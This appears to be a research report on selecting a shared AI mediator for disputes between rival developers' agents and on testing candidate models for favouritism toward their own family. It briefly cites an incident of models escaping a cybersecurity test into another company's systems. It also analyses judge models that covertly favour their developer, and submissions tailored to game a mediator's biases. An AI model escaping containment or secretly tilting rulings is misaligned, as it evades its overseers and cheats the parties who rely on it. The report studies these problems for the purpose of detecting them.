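# Choosing a shared mediator model for AI agents from competing developers

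## What a shared mediator does and when each side accepts it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions for someone, such as buying, booking, negotiating, or writing and running code. A handful of competing companies train the models, and agents on rival models now meet as buyer and seller, as users of the same computing cluster, or as strangers when one firm's system enters another's network. Some of these meetings end in failed bargains, missed chances to cooperate, or disputes over who owes what. A shared mediator is a language model, or a set of them, that both sides agree to use in such cases. The companies best able to supply one are often those whose agents are in the dispute.

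The sides may have no contract with each other. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents*, a commentary from a company that sells arbitration and mediation, discusses the OpenAI models that escaped a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It expects the next case to be more ordinary, perhaps a purchasing agent that interacts badly with another company's pricing system. Firms like these never planned to deal with each other, so they haven't agreed on where to settle a dispute.

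An agent's developer trained the model, its operator runs the agent, and its principal is the person or firm the agent acts for. Suppose a travel agency runs an agent on Anthropic's model to book hotels for its customers, and a customer wants a refund from a hotel whose agent runs on Google's. The customer (the principal) wants the money, and the agency (the operator) wants the matter closed cheaply. Anthropic, the developer, has no money in the case but may still care how often agents on its model lose, since buyers of models will notice. Here, a side means one developer's agents and the principals they act for. The mediator also has a developer and an operator, and most of the difficulty in choosing a shared mediator comes from them.

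### Three jobs

A mediator's least demanding job is to recommend moves. Dai and Merotto (2026) study this role in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, using a standard economic model. The mediator commits in advance to a rule, each player privately reports what it knows, the mediator privately sends each player a recommendation, and each player then does as it likes. A player can therefore lie in its report and then ignore the advice. Dai and Merotto show that when firms compete on price and each firm's secret is its own cost, no mediator can convey useful information, though one sometimes can when the secret is the strength of the firm's demand. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) adds an option to stay out altogether and considers a stronger mediator that can verify what players report.

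A mediator can also make moves for agents that delegate to it, while the other agents make their own. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) train mediators of this kind alongside learning agents and treat recommending as the weaker variant.

The remaining job is ruling on disputes. When something has gone wrong and each side has its own account, the mediator reads the record and decides who owes what. Among humans, a mediator only helps the parties settle and an arbitrator rules, but this report uses "mediator" for a shared model that does either. The theory of mediators is mostly about recommending and acting. There is very little direct evidence on models that rule between rival developers' agents, so one has to reason from models that grade answers, human arbitration and theory.

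### Why delegating can pay

The prisoner's dilemma shows what a mediator adds. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Advice doesn't help, because an agent advised to cooperate still gets more by defecting, and the other agent can work that out.

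Now add a mediator with a published rule: if both agents delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that one. Each agent has three options, and the payoffs (row agent first) become:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own. When both delegate, neither gains by changing its choice alone, so this is an equilibrium. Delegating is also never worse than defecting, whatever the other agent does, as long as the mediator follows its rule. Both results depend on the mediator defecting for a lone delegator. If it cooperated instead, an agent that defected on its own would get 5, and the dilemma would return.

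Monderer and Tennenholtz presented the idea at a conference in 2006 and published it in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). In a short survey, *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), Tennenholtz goes through the same game with slightly different payoffs. He adds that the equilibrium is stable even if the two agents deviate together, since no other outcome is better for both, and that the mediator cannot force anyone to accept its services. In larger games, carrying out the threat can also badly hurt the agents that delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) has an example in which agents book restaurants with limited capacity, and a punishing mediator sends every delegating agent to the restaurant of the one that stayed out, to crowd it out.

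Language-model agents do delegate when offered a mediator. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, play four such dilemmas. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 with no help and about 0.70 when they could delegate. But GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, reached only 0.24 and often did not delegate when it should have. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium with the mediator in place. In the table above, an agent facing an opponent that is certain to defect gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it has no incentive to delegate.

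The mediators in *CoopEval* were plans that every player could read in full before choosing. It hardly mattered who wrote a plan, because the plan fixed every move.

### When one side's developer made the mediator

Nobody can look up a language model's behavior in a table, and its developer can change that behavior overnight. Suppose side A's developer made the mediator, and both agents have delegated to it. With probability *p*, the mediator breaks the rule by defecting for A's agent and cooperating for B's, which pays A 5 and B nothing. B's expected payoff from delegating drops to 3(1 − *p*). Staying out and defecting pays B only 1, so B should still delegate as long as 3(1 − *p*) is at least 1, meaning the mediator cheats it no more than two times in three.

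The lone-delegator clause is also open to abuse. Suppose that when only B delegates, the mediator cooperates for B with probability *q* where it should defect. A's agent can then stay out, defect, and expect 1 + 4*q*. If *q* is above one half, this is more than the 3 it would get by delegating, so A, whose side made the mediator, has a reason not to delegate and to exploit B instead.

B needs to know *p* and *q* to make these calculations, and its rival's developer is best placed to know them. The delegation game was attractive because neither agent had to trust the other, but if one side's developer supplies the mediator, the other side has to trust that developer.

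The developer need not intend any of this. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) had five models work alongside other agents and told them which model each agent was. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards agents of their own family, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards its own. These models were acting as managers and co-workers, and none was deciding a dispute. Grading answers is closer to mediation, and in *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that models gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of extra support to answers from their own family.

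The sides do not have to take a mediator from a party to the dispute on trust. They can choose among:

- an outside model, from a developer with no agent in the dispute;
- an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run and test a fixed copy;
- rotation, in which the developers' models take turns;
- a panel, in which models from several developers decide each case together by a vote or an average;
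- a joint audit of one candidate, with a scope, tests and an auditor that both sides have agreed.

People who evaluate AI systems already use some of these arrangements. *KiranaBench* (2026), a test in which language models run a simulated neighbourhood shop, uses one fixed model to play all the customers and suppliers, from a different model family than any system under test. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on a system that maintains documentation, scores the system's answers with three judges from three developers, none of them the developer of the system's own model. Neither project had two parties with money at stake who both had to agree.

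### The acceptance condition

None of these options removes all doubt, so a side needs to know how much doubt it can accept. That depends on its fallback, which is what happens if the sides can't agree on a mediator. The fallback might be human arbitration or no deal. A side accepts a mediator if it expects to do at least as well with it as with its fallback. In the delegation game the fallback was mutual defection, worth 1, which is why B could tolerate so much cheating.

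For disputes about money, the condition needs a measure of favouritism, here called tilt. Tilt is the change in one side's chance of winning a case, in percentage points, caused by using this mediator instead of a neutral reference. A side's stake is the difference, to that side, between winning and losing. The tilt against a side multiplied by its stake is what the tilt costs that side in an average case.

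Take some invented figures. The fallback costs each side 15 dollars a case and the mediator costs each side 1 dollar, so switching saves a side 14 dollars. It accepts if

tilt × stake ≤ 15 − 1 = 14 dollars.

A side can accept a mediator that tilts against it by up to 7 points on 200-dollar cases, but only 0.7 points on 2,000-dollar cases. These limits assume that the human arbitrators it would otherwise use are neutral. If it expects them to lean against it by 2 points, it can accept 2 more points of tilt from the mediator.

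A side can accept much more bias in small cases than in large ones. If it would win half its cases before a neutral judge, it could accept a mediator that always ruled against it, as long as the stake was 28 dollars or less. At 2,000 dollars, a tilt of one percentage point costs it 20 dollars, which is more than the whole saving. Nobody has shown that the favouritism found in answer grading carries over to disputes, but if it did, even the lowest of those figures would be about five times too high for a side to accept at that stake.

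The condition is only a minimum requirement, and a weak one. The two sides together save 28 dollars a case, and tilt only changes how they split it. With no tilt, each side gains 14 dollars. With a tilt of 7 points on 200-dollar cases, the favoured side gains all 28 dollars and the other does no better than its fallback. I doubt many companies would accept that split with a competitor. A side that insists on gaining at least half as much as its rival can tolerate a tilt of only about 2.3 points at that stake, a third of what the condition alone allows.

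### What else a side has to be able to accept

An incompetent mediator is tilted against whichever side has the better cases. If a mediator decides by coin toss, a side that deserves to win 70 per cent of its cases will win only 50 per cent. That tilt of 20 points costs it an average of 40 dollars on each 200-dollar case. *KiranaBench* chose its fixed model for competence. It ran three candidates on 150 real e-mails from an earlier version of the test and examined the 44 that they read differently. The chosen model was wrong on 9 of these, and the others on 14 and 15. It did not check the 106 e-mails on which all three agreed, so it would have missed any error they shared. Two sides could run the same kind of trial on their own old disputes.

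Confidentiality is harder because a mediator has to see what the sides hide from each other to do any of its jobs well, such as the lowest price a seller would take or the logs of a security breach. If a rival hosts the mediator, those secrets go to the rival's computers. A mediator that pools both sides' data could also harm people outside the arrangement, such as their customers, even if both sides are content with it. Dai and Merotto cite RealPage, whose software combined non-public data from competing landlords to recommend apartment rents, as one of the services that have drawn regulators' attention.

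The model also has to be fixed and known. Delegating was an equilibrium under one particular rule, so if the rule changes, each side has to work out again whether to delegate. Ivanov and colleagues found that a mediator could achieve more when agents committed for several steps at a time, but longer commitments also leave each side exposed for longer to updates it doesn't know about.

The two sides also need a way to contest a ruling, because the mediator will sometimes rule on a bad record. JAMS observes that only a few engineers on each side may understand what happened, and that every organisation describes its own conduct in the most favourable light. If contesting means taking the case to the 15-dollar fallback, the loser of a 200-dollar case should contest whenever it sees more than a 7.5 per cent chance of reversal. For a 2,000-dollar case the threshold is 0.75 per cent, so almost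 every loser would contest and the saving would be lost. Some matters should not go to the mediator at all. JAMS, which sells mediation, concedes that mediation cannot replace forensic investigation, mandatory reports to regulators or the rights of third parties who did not take part.

Last, each side needs to be able to leave. The theory depends on this, because in every version above an agent can decline the mediator, and that freedom constrains what the mediator can do. When Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator to maximise the agents' total reward, agents sometimes refused to commit to it, either because its aims differed from theirs or to exploit agents that had committed. Adding the agents' own incentives as constraints on the training dealt with both problems. But a side that can leave without penalty could do so after every loss, so the sides also need a reason to stay.

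### Ties that give a developer an interest

A developer can have an interest in a mediator that carries another company's name. The interest is clearest when the developer owns the mediator, because it gains when its own side wins and can alter the model. Investment creates a similar but weaker interest, whether the developer holds shares in the mediator's maker or the maker holds shares in the developer. Even without shares, a company that runs the mediator on its servers may be able to read what the sides submit, change the instructions or switch the model off, and a maker that depends on that company for computing has a reason to keep it happy.

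Shared training is the easiest tie to miss, because two models may start from the same base, or one may have learned from the other's output, with no money passing between their makers. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge model's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families. Once they allowed for that predictability, the same-family effect shrank by 61 per cent. They present this as a description, not a cause. If familiarity does drive the effect, a model from an unrelated company could show the same lean, and a developer would have reason to push for a mediator to which its agents' prose is familiar. *Mind the Gap* counts two models as one family when they come from the same developer, so its definition would miss such a case. The same project ran a fourth judge from the same family as the system it was scoring, and that judge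 did not consistently favour the system. A tie is therefore a reason to test a candidate mediator, though some tied candidates will pass.

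## Testing whether a candidate favours its own developer's agents

An evaluator can test for favouritism by giving the same disputes to the candidate and to other models, then comparing how often the candidate's own developer's agents win. If those agents win 62 per cent of the cases before the candidate and 54 per cent before the other models, the strength of their cases can't explain the gap. The candidate's win rate alone can't separate favouritism from merit, because its developer's agents may have had the better cases.

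### Why one judge's results mislead

Those two percentages are real, but they come from graded answers, not disputes. Awuni and colleagues collected answers to 194 prompts from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). One judge from each family then compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge graded its own answers.

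A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half. A pair also counts as one half if the judge picked different winners in the two orders. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that judge *j* gives to family *c*. It splits into

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*)

where *b*(*c*) is the strength of family *c*'s answers across all four judges, and *g*(*j*, *c*) is the extra support that judge *j* in particular gives them. The *b* terms add up to zero over the four families, and the *g* terms add up to zero for each judge and for each family.

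The naive score compares the support a judge gives its own family *f* with the average support it gives the other three. The strengths of the other three add up to −*b*(*f*), so the comparison works out as

naive score = 4/3 × (*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)).

Quality, *b*(*f*), is still in there. The corrected score compares the support that family *f* gets from its own judge with the average it gets from the other three judges. Quality is the same on both sides and cancels:

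corrected lift = 4/3 × *g*(*f*, *f*).

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Naive score (points) | Corrected lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 6 | 8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 6 | 3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 | 7.6 |

Qwen and Yi have identical corrected lifts, but Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks unbiased on the naive score. Qwen had the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Across the four families, the naive score correlated 0.95 with ability, so it mostly measured which family wrote better answers.

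The corrected lift averaged 6.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. It changed little when Awuni and colleagues added verdicts from human annotators who didn't know which model had written what. When they re-ran the analysis in 72 variants, the lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

Lift differs from tilt because tilt compares a mediator with a neutral reference, and the other three judges weren't neutral. Suppose every judge adds *t* points to its own family whenever that family is in the pairing. A family then gains *t* with its own judge. With each of the other judges, it loses *t* in one pairing out of three, or *t*/3 on average. The lift is the difference, 4*t*/3, so a lift of 6.7 points corresponds to a tilt of about 5, and the smallest lift, 3.4, to a tilt of about 2.6. Even the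 smaller tilt is more than three times the 0.7 points that a side could accept on 2,000-dollar cases in the earlier example.

### Finding a neutral reference

Two developers who test only their own two models can't tell how much each model favours its own developer. The gap between the win rate of A's agents when A's model mediates and when B's model mediates is the sum of both models' tilts. If the gap is 10 points, each model may be off by 5, or one may be off by 10 and the other by nothing. To find out, the developers need a third reference, either models from other developers or human decisions.

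*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses human scores to measure how much models favour their own answers and those from their family. Nine models scored 5,364 answers that three trained annotators had also scored. The researchers then fitted an equation in which a model's score depends on the human score, the model's general leniency, a bonus for its own answers and a bonus for answers from its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, and GPT and Claude models also gave one to answers from their families. Llama and Mistral models showed no family bonus, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

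This method's weakness for disputes is that it assumes people and models have the same preferences apart from favouritism. If a model prefers long submissions and people don't, that difference can show up as favouritism in the equation or hide real favouritism. Human references are also noisy. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the two annotators they kept agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

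### The test as a procedure

Adapted to disputes, the crossed test has five steps.

1. Agree on a set of old or realistic cases before anyone has seen how a candidate rules on them.
2. Have both sides' agents argue both roles in every case, so that A's agent is the claimant once and the respondent once.
3. Delete the names of models and developers from the files.
4. Give every file to every candidate and to the reference judges, under the same instructions, once with the claimant's submission first and once with the respondent's.
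5. Compare how different judges treat the same side.

Cases are easier to find than they used to be. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CyberJurors*, assembled 6,000 real online shopping disputes to reflect the decisions of crowdsourced jurors. The fourth step can follow an example from legal research. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave 20 judge configurations the same facts, legal issue and arguments from two advocates, with the arguments in random order. Some configurations used the same model at different reasoning settings, and the two sides should likewise treat a change of reasoning setting as a change of judge.

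The second step does most of the work. Take A's win rate as claimant and its win rate as respondent on the same set of facts. If the claims are strong, or if the judge leans towards claimants, the first goes up and the second goes down by the same amount. Their average is

0.5 + *k* + *t*

where *k* is how much better A's agents argue than B's, and *t* is the judge's tilt towards A. A neutral reference judge that reads the same files gives 0.5 + *k*, and subtracting one from the other leaves *t*.

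### Order effects

Reading every file in both orders doubles the cost, but the results of Awuni and colleagues show why it's worth it. Their judges picked a different winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order changed. A judge with a steady preference, which chooses its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, will contradict itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed one half. A higher rate means that the judge is following position. A judge that picks the first answer with probability *q*, regardless of content, contradicts itself with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The Gemma judge contradicted itself on 78.8 per cent of pairs, which fits a judge that picks the first answer 88 per cent of the time.

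All four families date from 2024, and newer models may be steadier. The direction of the order effect also varies. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models debated in turn, and the judge favoured whichever spoke second, regardless of which models were debating. The claimant normally goes first in a dispute, so an order effect would look like a lean towards claimants or respondents.

Averaging the two orders cancels the effect of position but also discards evidence, because a pair on which the judge contradicts itself counts as one half and adds nothing to the measured lift. On the pairs where their judges stuck to one winner, Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 21.1 points, about three times the headline figure. They don't treat this as a better estimate, because it selects pairs after the fact and Qwen supplied many more of them than Gemma. The reversal rate also matters in itself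 for a mediator, since a candidate that changes its ruling in half the cases when the files swap places is unusable, even if its average tilt is zero.

### From answers to agents

Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing how models judge agents in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* Seven models acted as customer-service agents, handling complaints from simulated customers of airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. Four models then scored how well each agent had treated the customer and how fair the remedy was. Because some judges are more generous than others, the researchers converted each judge's scores into standard deviations from that judge's own average. They then subtracted the other three judges' average for the same conversation, which makes this a crossed test too.

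All four judges gave their largest bonus to their own family: 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. In a dispute, what counts is the gap between the bonus for a judge's own agent and the bonus for the opponent. Subtracting one from the other in their results gives:

| Judge | against a DeepSeek agent | against a GPT-5 agent | against a Llama agent | against a Qwen agent |
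|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.02 | – | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.49 | – | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.30 | – |

The DeepSeek judge was close to neutral between its own agents and GPT-5's, but not between its own and Llama's. Favouritism therefore depends on the opponent, and passing the test against one doesn't show that a candidate would pass against another. For a rough idea of scale, suppose two agents did equally well, their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the higher score wins. A gap of 0.49 then raises the favoured agent's chance of winning from 50 to about 64 per cent, while a gap of 0.02 raises it by less than one percentage point.

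These biases hardly changed the overall ranking, because the differences in quality were bigger than the favouritism. All four judges put GPT-5's agent first and DeepSeek's second, so the DeepSeek judge placed a rival above its own family. In a dispute between two well-matched sides, the same favouritism could decide the outcome. The agents in this experiment also weren't opponents. Each dealt with a customer, and the judge scored its service without deciding who owed money.

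### Hiding the names

Removing developers' names from the file may not be enough to prevent favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all the answers with the names hidden and the order shuffled. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

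The judges ranked the answers to 200 of the questions again, this time with every author named. The average bias fell only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so most of the preference must come from the text itself. Dropping the scoring criteria and asking only for an overall ranking didn't help either. The study has no human benchmark yet, because the physicians' review is unfinished, and each judge ran only once per condition.

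Their results show, with much newer models, that naive counts can still mislead. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's in 99.4 per cent of comparisons, but the other judges also put it first. Qwen 3.8 27B did so in only 18.8 per cent, yet rated its own answers higher than any other judge did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher than they did. The two sides should test candidates on the kind of ruling they will rely on, because a judge's marks can show the opposite bias from its rankings.

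Names should still be removed, because telling a model which model it is can make it favour its own name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to attach a model's name to each word in lists of good and bad words. When GPT-4o's instructions didn't mention its identity, it showed no preference between GPT and Gemini. When one added line told it that it was ChatGPT, 94 per cent of its choices favoured GPT over Gemini. When the line said it was Gemini, under 1 per cent did. The judges in the medical study played the role of "an expert US physician", which may be why names had so little effect there. A mediator's instructions shouldn't tell it which model it is, and whoever writes those instructions could create a preference with one sentence.

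The studies disagree about which developer's models favour their own family most. GPT-5 had the weakest such preference of the four judges scoring service agents, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest of the eight ranking medical answers. Llama models showed no family bonus in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the smallest lift in the one by Awuni and colleagues, and the largest bonus in the one by Ng and colleagues. The model versions, tasks and measures all differ, so one study's results for a developer are a poor substitute for testing the candidate itself on the kind of case it will mediate.

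### Leaning towards a type of party

A mediator can favour one side for reasons unrelated to who made the agents. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean (Wolters Kluwer), describes an experiment on 99 real disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Lemon's customers complain about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges, and the company sends some of these complaints to Kleros, a platform where randomly chosen crowd jurors decide them. The experimenters gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the jurors' instructions and decision rules.

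ChatGPT ruled for the consumer in 3 of the 99 cases and Claude in 14, which was closer to the human jurors. The experimenters then ran the same cases through Claude Opus 4.8, the next version, which gave the same ruling as its predecessor in 88. Ten of the other 11 rulings switched from the consumer to the platform and one switched the other way, raising the platform's win rate from 86 to 95 per cent.

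One of the changed cases concerned a payment of about 60 dollars on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon had no record of authentication. The older version treated that as a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the customer. The newer version accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim. The newer version's reading may well be better in law, but the parties never chose it. They could have set the burden of proof in the mediator's instructions.

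All three authors have a stake in the subject. Ast founded and runs Kleros, George is its director of research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros sells decisions by panels of jurors, and the article recommends panels of models over single models. The authors have published the data, so others can check the counts.

They report no second run of the same version, so it is unclear how many of the 11 changes were due to chance. The direction of the changes is harder to attribute to chance. If the two versions were equivalent, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as ten to one, in either direction, would occur about 1.2 per cent of the time.

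Neither party in these cases was a developer's agent, so the experiment doesn't measure same-family preference. But a lean towards companies can still produce a tilt between developers. Suppose A's agents act for companies in 80 per cent of cases and for consumers in the rest, while B's agents are on the other side. The new version moved about 9 cases in 100 towards companies, so A's win rate would rise by 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 9 = 5.4 points, about the size of the tilt implied by the graded answers. Swapping the agents' roles shows whether the mediator favours a developer or companies, because only favouritism towards a developer follows its agents into either role. A lean towards companies is no reason to prefer an outside model. For example, ChatGPT would be an outside model in a dispute between Anthropic's and Google's agents, but it ruled for the platform more often than either version of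 Claude.

### New versions

Work on graded text suggests that the shift between Claude versions was not due to chance. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), models reviewed scientific papers. The share accepted fell by 52 points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Re-running the same version changed the verdict on 0 to 5 papers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) ran each open-weight judge twice to separate the effect of changing versions from the variation between runs. Some items in a judge's top 30 per cent changed when the same version was re-run, but changing the version increased this turnover by 12 to 35 points.

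Nobody can predict the direction of a candidate's bias from its developer's name. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tracked essay scoring across five version changes and found that scoring became harsher after some and more lenient after others, by varying amounts, even within one model family. It set out to show that agreement stays equivalent across updates, but none of the five changes passed that test. A clean result for one version therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next. Versions can also change quickly, as Anthropic alone released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026.

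### How many cases

A test that finds no favouritism reassures a side only if it was large enough to find some. Suppose one set of cases goes to the candidate and a different set to the reference, and A's true win rate is near 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a tilt of *d* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each set needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ *d*²

cases. For a tilt of 5 points, *d* is 0.05 and *n* is about 1,570.

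The test needs far fewer cases if both judges get the same ones, because the cases on which they agree cancel out. If *u* is the share of cases on which they disagree, the number needed is about (1.96 + 0.84)² × *u* ÷ *d*². The two Claude versions disagreed on 11 per cent. At that rate, 345 cases are enough to detect a 5-point tilt.

| Tilt to detect | Separate cases, per judge | Same cases, judges disagree on 30% | Same cases, judges disagree on 11% |
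|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 800 | 480 | 175 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 940 | 345 |
| 2.3 points | 7,400 | 4,450 | 1,630 |
| 0.7 points | 80,000 | 48,000 | 17,600 |

With 99 cases and 11 per cent disagreement, a test could reliably detect only a tilt of about 9 points or more. Ansari and colleagues calculated that they needed about 114 comparisons, but only to distinguish a 65 per cent win rate from 50 per cent, a difference three times the size of a 5-point tilt. In high-value disputes, where a side can accept a tilt of less than one point, no realistic collection of past cases will be large enough to detect a tilt that small, so the sides would have to generate cases or use the mediator only for small stakes.

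Running a case in both orders, or five times, doesn't increase the number of independent cases. Awuni and colleagues had 9,312 judgments but treated the 194 prompts as the units when they calculated their margins of error. Running 345 cases in two role assignments and two orders before three judges still produces only 4,140 rulings, less than half as many as theirs.

A test that finds no difference also doesn't show that there is none. The sides should agree in advance on the largest tilt they would accept, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. If the true tilt is zero, this takes roughly a tenth more cases than the table gives.

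### What carries over to disputes

The crossed comparison works the same way whether the judge is grading essays or claims, but the size of the bias may differ. Awuni and colleagues used open-ended questions in English and left out mathematics and code, where an answer can be checked. A dispute with a signed contract and a complete payment log is closer to the checkable kind, and may leave a judge less room for its preferences. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), models with access to public information agreed closely with the final outcomes of disputes over how prediction markets should pay out. They could still be biased in the few remaining cases, which are likely to be the hard ones.

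The room for favouritism depends on who wrote the documents in the case file. Much of the same-family effect that Awuni and colleagues measured was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge. In a dispute, the agents' models write the messages and submissions, but not the contract or the bank records. The sides can check whether style matters by having an unrelated model rewrite both submissions in one plain format and seeing whether the bias shrinks. Awuni and colleagues say the direct test of their explanation would be an experiment of this kind, which changes how familiar the text is while holding its quality constant, but they haven't run it.

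Disputes are also likely to be about particular actions, such as whether an agent should have confirmed a price before it paid. *Counsel* (2026) tests for favouritism at this level by comparing how often a judge criticises individual steps taken by agents from its own family and from other families, in tasks that include retail customer service. The two sides could run the same comparison on their own logs, which would reveal a mediator that overlooks one side's mistakes even if its final rulings looked balanced.

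The models that wrote the graded answers had nothing to gain from the judge, and no adjustment can correct for that. Agents in a dispute do, and their operators will learn what the mediator rewards. In the medical study, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, while longer replies from the service agents scored lower. The first side to discover a bias in either direction can write its submissions to suit, so a bias measured before the mediator starts work may be different a few hundred cases later.

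## Using a model from a developer outside the dispute, open or closed

If the mediator's developer has no agent in the dispute, neither side's submissions come from the mediator's own model family. That should remove the few points of extra support that models gave their own families when grading answers. The mediator can still favor one side for other reasons, and its developer may still care who wins.

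### What neutral umpires did for cricket

Nobody seems to have tested outside models on disputes between rival developers' agents, but cricket has used outside umpires in a similar way. Until 1994, both umpires at a Test match, a five-day game between national teams, came from the home country. The International Cricket Council, the sport's governing body, then required one umpire from a country that wasn't playing, and from 2002 it required two. A neutral umpire's country plays against both teams at other times, so the umpire is in much the same position as a developer that competes with both sides.

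The most contested decision is leg before wicket (LBW), in which the umpire judges whether a ball that struck the batter's leg would otherwise have hit the wicket. *Home bias in officiating* (Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton, 2015) counts these dismissals in 1,000 Tests from 1986 to 2012. *Can Awareness Reduce (and Reverse) Identity-driven Bias in Judgement?* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2023) counts them just before and during the pandemic, when travel limits brought home umpires back.

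| Umpires | Matches | LBWs per innings, home team | LBWs per innings, visitors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two home, 1986–2012 data | 206 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 0.25 |
| One home, one neutral, 1986–2012 data | 348 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.14 |
| Two neutral, 1986–2012 data | 446 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| Two neutral, 2017–2020 | 90 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| Two home in nearly all matches, 2020–2022 | 63 | 1.42 | 1.46 | 0.04 |

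In the older data, the gap shrinks as neutral umpires replace home umpires, and Sacheti and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for team strength and innings length. Video review can't explain the pattern, because only about 7 per cent of the matches used it, according to The Conversation's *It's just not cricket*. But in the newer data the gap was 0.32 with two neutral umpires, so part of the home advantage must come from something else, such as knowing the pitch, or from chance. When home umpires returned, the gap closed. Chowdhury and colleagues think these umpires overcompensated, because the old bias was notorious and teams could challenge their decisions with ball-tracking technology.

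*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Fernando and George, 2022) has a better comparison, because one-day internationals kept two home umpires after 1994. Relative to those games, having one neutral umpire led to 14 per cent more discretionary decisions against the home team and 23 per cent fewer against the visitors. Decisions with little discretion didn't change, which suggests that an outside mediator will matter most where the record leaves room for judgement.

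Much of the improvement came from the home umpires, who gave 12 per cent fewer decisions against visitors when they worked beside a neutral colleague. The effect didn't last into their next match, and off-field monitors whose reports influenced umpires' contracts made little difference. Fernando and George attribute the home umpires' improvement to social pressure, which probably doesn't work on a language model. They also found that a second neutral umpire added nothing, but Sacheti and colleagues found that the bias disappeared only with two. Sacheti and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Tests that found no significant effect, and a study of football's Champions League that found home bias despite neutral referees.

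Cricket therefore gives moderate support to the idea that outsiders reduce favouritism in judgement calls. It also shows why a favoured side might want an outsider. In 1986 Pakistan's captain, Imran Khan, was irritated that people credited his team's home record to biased umpires, so he insisted on two Indian umpires for a match against West Indies in Lahore. A developer whose agents keep winning when its own model mediates has the same difficulty convincing others that the wins were fair.

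### What a third developer may want

Suppose an Anthropic agent and an OpenAI agent agree to use Google's Gemini, a closed model that runs on Google's servers, as a mediator. Google competes with both companies in selling models. It has also invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so OpenAI has good reason not to treat Gemini as an outsider.

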